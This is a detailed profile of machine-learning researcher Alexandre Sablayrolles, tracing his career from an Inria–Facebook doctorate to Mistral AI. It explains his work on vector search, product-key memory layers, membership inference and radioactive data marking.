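# Alexandre Sablayrolles: career and research from Inria and Meta to Mistral AI

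## Education, joint doctorate and career to date

Alexandre Sablayrolles is a machine-learning researcher who did his doctorate jointly at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris. He then worked on privacy and watermarking at the same company, now Meta. Since October 2023 he has been an author on papers from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Most people know him through two of those papers, *Mistral 7B* and *Mixtral of Experts*, which describe models that anyone can download and run. Researchers who study privacy and data provenance know him for earlier work on whether someone with a trained model can tell which data it was trained on.

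Most of the early dates in Sablayrolles's career come from Inria's annual reports. The best guide to the later dates is his list of papers on dblp, a computer science bibliography. As of October 2025, that list contained 29 distinct works, counting a preprint and its conference version as one.

### Training, loss and embeddings

Nearly everything he has written concerns neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. A program gives the network an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the right label. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 90% and about 4.6 if p is 1%. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss and moves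 on to the next example, typically going through the whole collection many times. Networks tend to have a lower loss on the examples they trained on than on new ones, and much of his privacy research uses this difference.

Before a neural network produces an answer about a photograph, it turns the photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector), often several hundred long. Training tends to place the embeddings of similar pictures close together, so a computer can find photographs that resemble a given one by comparing embeddings instead of pixels.

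### A doctorate between Inria and Facebook

Sablayrolles was publishing with Facebook researchers before he began his doctorate. He wrote his first preprint, *How should we evaluate supervised hashing?* (September 2016), with Matthijs Douze, Hervé Jégou and Nicolas Usunier, and it appeared at a signal-processing conference the next year. Douze and Jégou later became his supervisors. The staff list in Inria's *Activity Report 2017* lists him as a doctoral student of the University of Grenoble, funded by Facebook, from March 2017. It does not give his earlier degrees.

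Inria's *Activity Report 2019* (2019) confirms that the arrangement was formally a CIFRE (*convention industrielle de formation par la recherche*), a French scheme for doctorates shared between a company and a public laboratory. The company hires the student, normally for three years, and pays the salary. The state refunds part of the cost through an association called the ANRT, which must first approve each project. The laboratory provides academic supervision, the university awards the degree, and a contract between the company and the laboratory settles practical matters such as who owns the results. The scheme would have appealed to someone in machine learning because a company like Facebook had computing power and engineering problems on a scale that few public laboratories could match.

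The public partner in the doctorate was Thoth, an Inria computer vision team in Grenoble. Its stated aim was to learn visual models from very large collections of images and video without having to label everything by hand. Cordelia Schmid, who led the team when Sablayrolles arrived, supervised him there, while Jégou and Douze supervised him at Facebook AI Research. The three supervisors had published together on image search years before.

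Thoth's collaboration with Facebook started in 2016, when Pauline Luc began a CIFRE doctorate and Facebook donated two servers with eight graphics processors. Sablayrolles followed in 2017 and Mathilde Caron in 2018, and Inria names Lina Mezghani as the newest doctoral student in 2019. Inria's topics for the partnership are mostly about recognising objects and actions, but they include image retrieval, where Sablayrolles's thesis work started.

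Sablayrolles co-authored seven works between the 2016 preprint and the summer of 2020. He is first author of five, which in machine learning usually means that he did most of the work. Jégou is on all seven, Douze on six and Schmid on four. This suggests that his day-to-day supervision probably came more from Facebook than from Inria, though author lists are a rough measure of who talked to whom.

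The subject of his doctoral research shifted over time. His papers from 2016 to 2018 are mainly about similarity search, which means finding the closest vectors in a large collection. *Déjà Vu*, a preprint of September 2018, examined how much image networks memorise. A paper at ICML 2019 covered membership inference (deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data), and *Radioactive data* (2020) covered marking images so that a model trained on them can be recognised. During the same period he taught a course on the fundamentals of machine learning for the African Masters of Machine Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda. Inria lists the course among the team's teaching for 2019.

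The end of his doctorate is harder to date than its beginning. The 2019 report still lists him as a student, and three years from March 2017 would have ended in the spring of 2020. The team's bibliography, Inria's *Publications*, lists *Radioactive data* under July 2020. Its theses for that year include those of his fellow students Dexiong Chen, Thomas Lucas and Daan Wynen, but not his.

### Meta: image transformers, then privacy

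After his doctorate, Sablayrolles continued to work with Facebook's researchers, but his first papers from this period moved away from search and privacy. He co-authored three papers in an image recognition series led by Hugo Touvron, another young researcher who worked with Jégou.

The best known is *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, known as DeiT, which was released as a preprint in December 2020 and appeared at ICML in 2021. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Google researchers had shown earlier in 2020 that a transformer could also classify images by treating small square patches of a picture as tokens, but their best results depended on a private Google dataset of some 300 million images. Touvron and his co-authors used only ImageNet,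 a public collection of over a million labelled pictures. To compensate for the smaller dataset, they heavily distorted the training images (cropping, recolouring, blending two pictures into one) and used an existing network of an older design as a teacher. DeiT adds one extra token to the patches, and training pushes the output at that token towards the teacher's answer, while the output at the ordinary classification token has to match the true label. The standard model, with 86 million parameters, reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet without a teacher, after less than three days of training on a single machine. With the teacher, the best version reached 85.2%. As a result, university groups could now train such models too.

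Sablayrolles is the fifth of six authors on DeiT. He is second of five on *Grafit*, which trains a network on coarse labels to distinguish finer, unlabelled categories. He is third of five on *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, which made it possible to train much deeper image transformers.

From 2021 he worked mainly on privacy. In September of that year he was one of twelve authors of Opacus, Facebook's software library for training neural networks with a mathematical privacy guarantee. All five of his new preprints in 2022 are about privacy. He also began to appear last in author lists, on three papers first released between late 2021 and late 2022. In this field the last author is normally the project's supervisor, so he was probably guiding the work of others within about two years of finishing as a student.

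Two more preprints followed in 2023. *EXACT*, from May, concerns an attack on a method for splitting training between several parties. In June came *Privately generating tabular data using language models*, which he wrote as first author with Yue Wang and Brian Karrer. He moved into language models with this paper, the last on privacy in the list, a few months before his name appeared on a Mistral paper.

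### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample founded Mistral AI in 2023, according to *Mistral AI*, a profile on Contrary Research, an investor's research site. The company set out to build efficient models that customers could run on their own machines, unlike the closed and very expensive models of its American rivals.

Sablayrolles had known at least one of the founders, Lample, for years. He was second author, after Lample, of *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which describes a component that gives a language model far more parameters with almost no extra computation. His link to Mensch is looser. Mensch published with Julien Mairal of the Thoth team in 2017 and 2018, while Sablayrolles was a student there, but whether Mensch and Sablayrolles met at that time is not on record. Pierre Stock, his co-author on four privacy papers from 2022 and 2023,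 also moved from Meta's privacy research to Mistral and is an author of *Mistral 7B*.

That paper came out in October 2023, so he probably moved around the middle of that year. A more precise date would be a guess, because papers often appear after their authors have changed jobs.

*Mistral 7B* describes a language model with about seven billion parameters that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark tested. Part of the design is meant to save memory and computation. For example, each layer of the network directly uses only the previous 4,096 tokens, and information from further back reaches the current token by passing up through the layers.

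*Mixtral of Experts*, from January 2024, goes further in the same direction. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. Mixtral has eight such blocks per layer, called experts, and a small additional network, the router, which computes a score for each expert from the token's current vector. The two experts with the highest scores process the token and the other six do nothing. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

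y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x),

where x is the token's vector, E₁ and E₂ are the two chosen experts, and the weights g₁ and g₂ come from their scores and add up to one. The choice is made afresh for each token and each layer. "Expert" is a slightly misleading word here, since no one assigns the blocks a subject and the authors found no clear division of labour by topic when they looked. The model has 47 billion parameters in total but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. (The total is less than eight times seven billion because the experts share the rest of the network.) It thus computes about as fast as a 13-billion-parameter model, although all 47 billion still have to fit in memory. On most of the benchmarks in the paper it equalled or beat Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The 2019 paper with Lample had pursued the same goal, more parameters without more computation, by different means.

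Sablayrolles is listed second on both *Mistral 7B* and *Mixtral*, but this does not indicate how much he contributed, because both papers list their authors (18 and 26, respectively) alphabetically by first name. *Pixtral 12B*, the October 2024 paper on a model that takes images as well as text, lists authors by surname, so his name appears well down the list.

Two papers from 2025 are a little more informative. *Magistral*, from June, covers models that Mistral trained to reason through problems step by step, and *Voxtral*, from July, covers models that take speech as input. Both list names in two alphabetical groups, with 19 names in the first group on *Magistral*, 14 in the first on *Voxtral*, and many more in the second on each. Papers with this layout usually put the core team first. Sablayrolles is in the second group both times, which suggests that he contributed but did not lead.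 *Devstral*, a September 2025 paper on a model for programming agents, has a single alphabetical list, so his position there doesn't indicate his role.

Sablayrolles has at least one later credit, on the Mistral paper *Ministral 3*, which is missing from the October 2025 bibliography. It appears on his profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers. The profile lists it as about two months old and *Mixtral* as about two years old, so *Ministral 3* must date from around the turn of 2026. This is the latest dated trace of him at the company. The credit does not give his job title or strictly prove that Mistral employed him at the time, because the company also credits outside partners. *Devstral*, for example, lists Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as an author.

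None of the Mistral papers in the bibliography is about privacy or tracing training data. His change of employer explains this just as well as a loss of interest would.

His opinions are known only through his papers, and 28 of the 29 works in dblp have co-authors. *Tracing Data through Learning with Watermarking*, the exception, is a single page in the 2021 proceedings of a workshop on information hiding. Mistral's executives often speak about regulation and open models, but their statements don't show what he thinks.

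## Doctoral work on similarity search

An image search engine can find the exact closest embeddings to a query by comparing it with every embedding in the collection, but with a billion images the first problem is memory. In Deep1B, a standard test collection of a billion image embeddings, each vector has 96 numbers at four bytes each, or 384 bytes. The whole collection therefore takes 384 gigabytes, more than an ordinary server keeps in working memory.

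A quantizer replaces each vector with a short code. The simplest quantizer has a list of reference points, called a codebook, and a vector's code is the number of the nearest reference point. The search then compares the query with reference points instead of the original vectors. With 64-bit (eight-byte) codes, a billion vectors fit in eight gigabytes. The search is less accurate, however, because it cannot distinguish between two vectors with the same code.

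A list of 2⁶⁴ reference points is too large to store, so practical quantizers build the points from parts. Product quantization, which Sablayrolles's three supervisors published in 2011, cuts each vector into pieces and gives each piece its own small codebook. With eight pieces and 256 reference points per piece, the computer stores only 2,048 points, but they combine into 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ possible vectors. A clustering algorithm normally chooses the points from sample data, so the quantizer adapts to the data.

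### A flaw in the test for supervised hashing

Hashing also turns images into short codes. In supervised hashing, the program learns from labelled images, so two pictures of dogs get similar codes even if they don't look much alike. Researchers usually tested these methods by training on a labelled collection and searching the same collection with new images. A result counted as correct if it had the same label as the query.

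Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2016) showed in *How should we evaluate supervised hashing?* that a trivial method does very well on this test. It trains an ordinary classifier on the collection, predicts the query's class, and returns every image with that label. Each image needs only its label as a code, which takes four bits for ten classes and ten bits for a thousand.

On ImageNet this method scored a mean average precision of 66.4% with 10 bits per image, while the published method they compared it with scored 62.0% with 128 bits. Mean average precision is 100% when every correct image ranks above every wrong one. Both methods used the same network to describe the images, so better features cannot explain the gap. Results were mixed when only some of the images had labels. With 5,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the four-bit version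 scored 36.7%, below the 40.2% of a published 64-bit method. To beat that, they had to keep the classifier's probabilities for all ten classes and compress them to 64 bits, which gave 41.8%.

The trick works because all the right images come first whenever the classifier guesses the class correctly, so a classifier with 70% accuracy scores at least 70%. The test measured classification of known classes, but a real image collection keeps growing and gains classes that nobody had labelled when the codes were designed.

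Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore proposed two alternative tests, both of which train the hashing method on 75% of the classes and evaluate it on the other 25%. The first tests retrieval, using images from the unseen classes as both the collection and the queries. The second trains a new classifier on the compressed vectors of the unseen classes and measures its accuracy. Their baseline was plain product quantization, which uses no labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the baseline scored 22.0% in retrieval with four bytes per image, against 22.8% without compression, so a supervised method had little left to gain. The classification test left much more room for improvement, with about 47% accuracy at four bytes and 69.6% without compression.

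### Spreading vectors: fitting the data to the quantizer

The main paper from this part of the doctorate drops labels and returns to the basic problem of finding nearest neighbours from short codes. Learning better codes with a neural network is hard because the network has to be trained through a quantizer. A small adjustment to the parameters usually leaves a vector's code unchanged, so there is no signal to show whether the adjustment helped.

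Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues avoided this in *Spreading vectors for similarity search* (2018) by reversing the usual approach. They fixed the quantizer in advance and trained a network to rearrange the data to suit it.

Their quantizer is a lattice, a regular arrangement of points defined by a formula. It consists of all points with whole-number coordinates on a sphere of radius r centered at the origin. In 24 dimensions, r² = 79 gives enough points for a 64-bit code. To find the point nearest a vector quickly, the program sorts the vector's coordinates by size, ignoring their signs, compares the result with a short list of templates, and then restores the order and signs. Decoding also requires no codebook.

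The weakness of a lattice is that it spaces its points evenly, while real embeddings form clumps. Many lattice points would go unused, and a few would each have to stand for a crowd of images. The network's job is to spread the data out first. It is small by current standards, with three layers, and it maps each vector to a point on a sphere of radius one, in 16 to 40 dimensions in the published settings. Its training loss has two parts:

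L = L_rank + λ L_KoLeo

The ranking term keeps neighbours together. For a vector x, the training program picks a vector x⁺ from its ten nearest neighbours in the original data, and a vector x⁻ that is currently the 50th nearest to x on the sphere. Writing f for the network, the term is

L_rank = max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖).

This term is positive only when the true neighbour ends up farther away than the other vector. Without it, the network could scatter the data evenly but at random, and the search would return unrelated images.

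The ranking term is not enough by itself. A network that sent every vector to the same point would make both distances zero, and so would have a ranking loss of zero. The second term prevents this kind of collapse. For a batch of n vectors, let ρᵢ be the distance from f(xᵢ) to the nearest other point. Then

L_KoLeo = −(1/n) Σ log ρᵢ.

The name comes from Kozachenko and Leonenko, who showed how to estimate the entropy of a distribution (here, how evenly it spreads) from nearest-neighbour distances. Because of the logarithm, moving two points from 0.01 to 0.02 apart lowers the loss as much as moving them from 0.5 to 1. The push is therefore strongest between points that almost coincide and weakens as they separate. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. On one dataset, its best values ranged from 0.05 in 16 dimensions to 0.005 in 40.

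To check that the data had spread out, Sablayrolles and his co-authors measured how often the distance from one point to its nearest neighbour exceeds the distance from another point to its 100th nearest. This happens about half the time in very uneven data and almost never in perfectly even data. The network reduced the rate from 20.8% to 5.0%.

They tested the codes on two collections of a million vectors, with 10,000 queries each. Deep1M is the first million vectors of Deep1B, and BigAnn1M contains SIFT descriptors, which are older, hand-designed descriptions of image patches. They compared the codes mainly with OPQ, an improved form of product quantization that first rotates the data, and LSQ, a slower quantizer whose accuracy was close to the best available. The table shows recall at 10 for 64-bit codes, which is the share of queries whose true nearest neighbour is among the first ten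 results.

| Method | Deep1M | BigAnn1M | Time to encode a million vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPQ | 50.3% | 63.6% | 5.5 s |
| LSQ | 61.4% | 76.2% | 122.1 s |
| Lattice without the network | 42.5% | 60.6% | 5.3 s |
| Network, then OPQ | 62.8% | 71.1% | 11.4 s |
| Network, then lattice | 66.9% | 75.8% | 8.5 s |

When a standard linear method replaces the network to reduce the dimensions, the lattice does worse than OPQ, so the gain comes from spreading the data. The network also improves OPQ, although it was not trained for that purpose. Training the network and lattice together added less than a point on either collection. The new method is clearly more accurate than LSQ on Deep1M and roughly level with it on BigAnn1M, and it encodes about 14 times faster. Searching is somewhat slower than with product quantization, taking 7.5 milliseconds per million comparisons instead of 4.9.

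The advantage held at a billion vectors. On Deep1B, recall at 10 was 37.8%, against 26.1% for OPQ, and on the full BigAnn it was 36.5%, against 21.3% for OPQ. More than 60% of queries still missed their true nearest neighbour, because eight bytes per vector are too few to distinguish reliably among a billion.

### Link and Code

In *Link and code*, Douze, Sablayrolles and Jégou (2018) used more memory to get higher accuracy. The fastest accurate methods at the time linked each vector to some of its neighbours and searched by following the links, but they kept every vector uncompressed, and nobody had scaled them to a billion vectors. Link and Code stores compressed vectors together with the links. It also uses the links to correct compression errors, estimating each vector as a weighted mix of its own code and its neighbours' codes. On Deep1B, the first result was the true nearest neighbour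 for about 67% of queries, in 3.5 milliseconds per query. The method closest in speed reached 45.6%, though with 20 bytes per vector instead of 108.

### Product keys: fast search inside a language model

In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea behind product quantization to give a language model more parameters with little extra computation. They replaced an ordinary block of a transformer layer with a large table. Each slot in the table has a key and a value, which is a vector. The model turns the current token's vector into a query, finds the 32 keys that match it best, and outputs a weighted sum of their values. Training adjusts the keys and values along with the rest of the network.

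Their main experiments used 262,144 slots. Comparing every query with that many keys would be slow, so the authors built the keys from halves. There are two sets of 512 half-keys, and each full key joins one half from the first set to one from the second, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. The search works as follows:

1. Cut the query into two halves.
2. Compare the first half with the 512 half-keys in the first set, and the second half with the 512 in the second set. This takes 1,024 comparisons of half-length vectors.
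3. Keep the best 32 half-keys from each set.
4. Add up the scores for all 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs and keep the best 32 pairs.

Unlike product quantization, this search is exact. The score of a full key is the sum of the scores of its halves. If a key's first half is not among the best 32 in its set, then 32 other keys share its second half and have a better first half, so the key can't be in the overall top 32. (The model runs four such searches for each token, each with its own half-keys, over the same table of values.)

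Sablayrolles and his co-authors trained the models on 28 billion words of English news and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 words. A standard model with 12 layers scored 17.7 and one with 24 layers scored 16.0. A 12-layer model with one memory layer scored 15.6 and ran almost twice as fast as the 24-layer model. The same held for wider models, where the 12-layer model with memory scored 13.7 and the 24-layer model scored 14.0. These figures cover only next-word prediction on news articles, and the researchers did not test whether the models answered questions better.

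Uneven use of space was a problem here too. In a smaller model with about a million slots, the queries at first reached only 25.8% of them. Normalising the queries across each batch raised this to 80.3% and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0.

### What lasted

This work had limited influence on search itself. Douze, who supervised it and co-wrote most of it, concluded in his opinion paper *Machine learning and high dimensional vector search* (2025) that machine learning has had "very little impact" on vector search. No learned method appears in the current benchmarks at any scale, and the most advanced learning tool in wide use is k-means, a clustering algorithm that long predates deep learning.

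Douze, who co-wrote *Spreading vectors*, cites it as a direct attempt to make learning useful for search, and gives several reasons why such attempts run into limits. Comparing a query with every vector already gives a perfect answer, so a learned method can only reduce the resources a search needs, and the arithmetic it has to beat is already very fast. Larger networks often model the data no better than small ones or k-means, and nobody has yet explained why. Computing has also become so cheap that many users can simply compare everything. Douze still sees some use for learning in compression.

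The KoLeo term has done much better outside search. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a Meta image model that learns from unlabelled pictures. The model's training loss includes the KoLeo term, credited to Sablayrolles. Removing it from the full training method lowered the score for retrieving photographs of the same landmark from 63.9% to 55.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only half a point and segmentation scores hardly changed. So the term mostly helped the model find near neighbours, as Sablayrolles and his co-authors had designed it to do.

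Jégou is an author of both papers, so the idea first spread within one laboratory. Meta kept the term for the much larger model in *DINOv3* (2025), which has 6.7 billion parameters. There it has a weight of 0.1 and is computed over groups of 16 images. Others now use the term because they follow Meta's recipe. *Growing to See* (2026), a paper on more efficient training, includes it with the same weight, as does *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026), which applies the method to electron microscopy. The term is a small part of these systems, but researchers still use it eight years after it was introduced.

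Product-key memory was adopted more slowly. Most developers who wanted more parameters without more computation chose mixtures of experts, as Mistral did with Mixtral. In late 2024, *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) built on product keys, and a month later Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, revived them at Meta with up to 128 billion memory parameters. Much of their work was engineering, because graphics processors handle scattered reads from a huge table poorly. On factual questions, a model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and the largest memory came close to a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, which had used ten times as much computation in training.

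Berges and colleagues also reported beating mixture-of-experts models of equal size and compute, but those models used only one expert per token. In *UltraMemV2*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) judged that most earlier memory layers only matched models with one active expert, while leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 use eight. Their own redesign at ByteDance matched eight-expert models and did better on tasks that depend on memorising long texts. It was behind in mathematics, coding and reasoning after the first stage of training, and caught up only after further training on high-quality data.

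A newer application relies on each token using only a few slots. A finished model trained on new facts tends to lose old ones, because it uses the same parameters for both. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) updated only the slots that the model used heavily for the new facts and rarely for ordinary text. After the model learned 1,000 new facts this way, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the parameters and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the approach to existing models by adding memory layers after their original training.

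Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, went further by letting the model rewrite its memory while reading. Their model could find a detail in texts of 128,000 tokens after training on texts of only 4,000. The Engram module in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) is an alternative to product keys for building memory tables. It finds its entries directly from the last few tokens of text, without searching over keys, and was tested in a model with 27 billion parameters.

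## Detecting what a model was trained on

In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) studied how many images a network can memorise when trained only to do that, and whether a tester can tell which dataset a network was trained on or whether a particular image was in its training data.

To measure memorisation, the researchers picked random images from a collection of 15 million small pictures and trained networks to output yes for those and no for the rest. Recording which n images out of N were picked takes about n log₂(N/n) + 1.44n bits. For 20,000 images out of 15 million, this is about 11 bits per image, or 220,000 bits in total. A network with 300,000 parameters recognised 20,000 images with 90% accuracy, so it stored somewhat less than one bit per parameter. The number of images it recognised fell to 10,000 when the researchers used data augmentation, a normal part of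 training image networks, by randomly mirroring the pictures and shifting them by a pixel during training.

The test for whole datasets works because classifiers tend to be more confident about images they trained on. With 10 to 20 images, the researchers could tell ImageNet's training set from an unrelated photo collection, and with 500 they could tell it from ImageNet's validation set, which comes from the same source. The test is useful for catching cheating, because the validation labels are public and someone could train on them to get a better score. When the researchers added 10 of the 50 validation images per class to the training data, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴. With one image per class it detected nothing, and with five the result was too weak to support an accusation.

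For single images, Sablayrolles and his co-authors predicted that an image was in the training set if the network's loss on it was below a threshold. Half of the test images were training images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Against ResNet-101, a large image network, the method was right 90.4% of the time without data augmentation and 68.0% with the full standard augmentation. A simpler method, which assumed that every correctly classified image was a training image, was right 76.3% and 65.4% of the time. Developers replace a network's final layers when they adapt it to a new task. The attack still worked a little after this change, with about 53% accuracy when the last block of layers was gone. They concluded that data augmentation protects privacy quite well.

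### When only the loss matters

An attacker with white-box access can see all of a network's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs or its loss. *Déjà Vu* notes that, despite the extra information, no white-box attack did substantially better than the black-box ones. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *White-box vs Black-box*.

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different sets of parameters. The authors assumed that the probability of ending up with parameters θ after training on examples z₁, …, zₙ is

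P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)),

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on example zᵢ and T, the temperature, sets how random training is. Parameters with a high total loss are exponentially less likely, and two sets of parameters with the same total loss are equally likely.

Now suppose an attacker knows all the other training examples and wants to find out whether z was among them too. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should compare how likely the observed parameters are with z in the training set and without it. Every other example contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so those factors cancel. Only the factor for z and a normalising constant remain, which gives

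log-odds that z was in the training set = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T + prior log-odds.

Here τ(z) is roughly the typical loss on z among models not trained on it. If T is 1, the typical loss is 2, the model's actual loss is 0.5 and the prior odds are even, then the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability that z was in the training set is about 82%.

The model's parameters appear in this formula only through the loss ℓ(θ, z). The threshold τ(z) depends on the data and the training method, but not on the model under attack. An attacker who doesn't know the other examples has to average over the possibilities, but each term in the average still depends on the parameters only through the loss. So if the assumption holds, an attacker with white-box access can do no better than one who sees only the loss.

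Nobody can compute τ(z) exactly for a real network, so Sablayrolles and his colleagues approximated it. The simplest approximation uses one threshold for all examples. A more careful one estimates a separate threshold for each example by training 30 other models. On CIFAR-10, these were right 77.1% and 77.6% of the time, respectively. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that reached 73.9%. It trains imitation models on known data, then trains another model to spot how their predictions differ between training images and new ones. On ImageNet, the 2019 figures are the same as those in *Déjà Vu*. The new contribution was the theory of why such a simple attack works.

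In one small experiment, with a linear classifier for trucks and boats, an attack that used the model's parameters beat the single threshold, by 57.0% to 54.4%. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a single threshold only roughly approximates the optimal rule.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) raise the more serious objection in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* They argue that the assumption about parameters does not describe stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The assumed distribution fits a procedure whose steps shrink towards zero and which adds carefully chosen noise, whereas ordinary training takes a limited number of fairly large steps. Under their model of ordinary training, the probability of a set of parameters also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss, which show how far one extra example would have moved the parameters.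 An attacker needs the parameters to compute the slope and curvature.

They built an attack on this result and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box attack that uses many reference models. On a dataset of shopping records, at a false alarm rate of 1%, their attack detected 13.7% of the training examples, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. It also did slightly better than LiRA on clothing pictures, but worse on handwritten digits.

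The comparison isn't quite fair, because their attack requires knowledge of every other training record and does much worse without it. To check whether this explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same knowledge, and their own attack still did better. However, the networks were tiny, one with only 32 hidden units, because calculating the curvature takes so much computation. The assumption behind the 2019 result therefore looks wrong for ordinary training, but it is still unknown how much an attacker could gain from a large model's parameters. Researchers still rely on the 2019 result. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) cites it as a reason to study only black-box attacks, along with the fact that real attackers rarely see the parameters.

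### Correcting for easy examples

A low loss may only mean that an example is easy. Almost any classifier will recognise a clear photograph of a common dog, even if it never trained on that photograph. The threshold τ(z) accounts for this in theory. Sablayrolles returned to it at Meta as last author of a paper led by Lauren Watson, an intern from the University of Edinburgh.

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, took any score that measures how well a model remembers an example, such as the negative of its loss, and subtracted the average score of reference models trained on similar data:

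calibrated score = s(model, z) − average of s(reference model, z).

An easy example gets a high score from all the models, so the difference between the target and reference scores is small. An example that only the target model handles well gets a high calibrated score. Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a less demanding version for attackers with white-box access. This version continues training the target model on other data until it starts to forget its original training examples, then uses the result as the reference.

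They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a random training example gets a higher score than a random new one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the loss as the score, calibration raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a set of German credit records. On ImageNet the gain was only 0.01, and on CIFAR-100 the AUC fell slightly.

Calibration sometimes lowered the attack's accuracy, from 71.2% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10, for example. The authors argued that accuracy is the wrong measure because it hides false alarms. In practice, most candidates were never in the training set. If only one in 100 was, an attack with a 10% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten examples for each one it got right. Unlike the original attack, the calibrated one could pick out a small group of examples that were almost all in the training set. It also found some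 training examples in models trained with weak differential privacy, the standard defence, but not when the privacy settings were strong.

*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes this idea as the basis for a range of more advanced attacks, but finds that it is not enough alone. Subtracting the reference score also raises the scores of some new examples with a fairly high loss, which the original attack would have classified correctly.

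### Radioactive data

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) proposed that the owner of a dataset mark the images before publishing them, so that any model trained on them carries a detectable trace. The owner then doesn't have to search a finished model for accidental traces. The name comes from the radioactive tracers used in medicine.

In the paper, Sablayrolles and his co-authors wrote that the signal from membership inference is too weak to count as evidence, and that the method can easily confuse two datasets with similar statistics. They wanted a p-value well below 0.1%. They also set three conditions for the marks: the changes to the images should be tiny, a model trained on them should be about as accurate as usual, and nobody should be able to find the marks by looking at the model's mistakes or relabelling the images. The last condition rules out deliberately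 wrong labels. Ordinary image watermarks don't work either, because a network learns only patterns that help it classify.

The method makes the mark useful for classification. The final layer of a classifier has one vector of weights per class, and the class whose weights best match the image's embedding (here called its features) wins. If all the marked dogs have features shifted slightly in the same direction, training will tilt the weights for "dog" in that direction too. The procedure has four steps:

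1. **Choose secret directions.** For each class, the owner draws a random direction u in the feature space and keeps it secret.
2. **Change the pixels.** Using an existing network, the owner adjusts each image so that its features move along u. The adjustment also penalises large changes to the pixels and to the features as a whole, sets a hard limit on how much any pixel can change, and allows for the random cropping that will probably happen in training.
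3. **Align the features.** A network that someone else trains from scratch has its own feature space, with no reason to match the old one. The owner runs unmarked images through both networks and finds the linear map that best converts one set of features into the other. This puts the new network's class weights into the old coordinates.
4. **Measure the angle.** For each class, the owner computes the cosine between the secret direction and the class weights.

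If the network was not trained on the marked images, u is a random direction unrelated to its weights. The cosine then averages zero, with a variance of 1/d in d dimensions. In 512 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. A cosine that high would occur by chance two or three times in a million.

A single class rarely has to provide that much evidence, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Their directions are independent, so the owner can combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ ln pᵢ over k classes with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If the cosine in every class were only about 0.023, each class would have a p-value of 0.3, but the combined p-value across 1,000 classes would be less than one in a billion.

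In the experiments, the marks changed a typical pixel by about two brightness levels out of 255, too little to see. The main result is a p-value below 10⁻⁴ when only 1% of the training images carry the mark, or about 13 per class. The table shows p-values for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The researchers made all the marks with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network.

| Network trained on the data | 1% marked | 2% marked | 10% marked |
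|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³¹ |
| DenseNet-121 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| VGG-16 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³³ |
| ResNet-18, without random cropping | 0.22 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

The marks carry over to quite different architectures, but marking 1% of the data is not always enough. At that level, the test falls short for VGG-16 and detects nothing in a ResNet-18 trained without random cropping. With random cropping, the ResNet-18 reaches the headline figure. Data augmentation thus strengthens the mark, while in *Déjà Vu* it weakened membership inference. The authors suggest that many crops of one image act as varied examples but all push the network's weights in the same direction. As a check, they ran the test on two public models trained without marked data and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected from chance.

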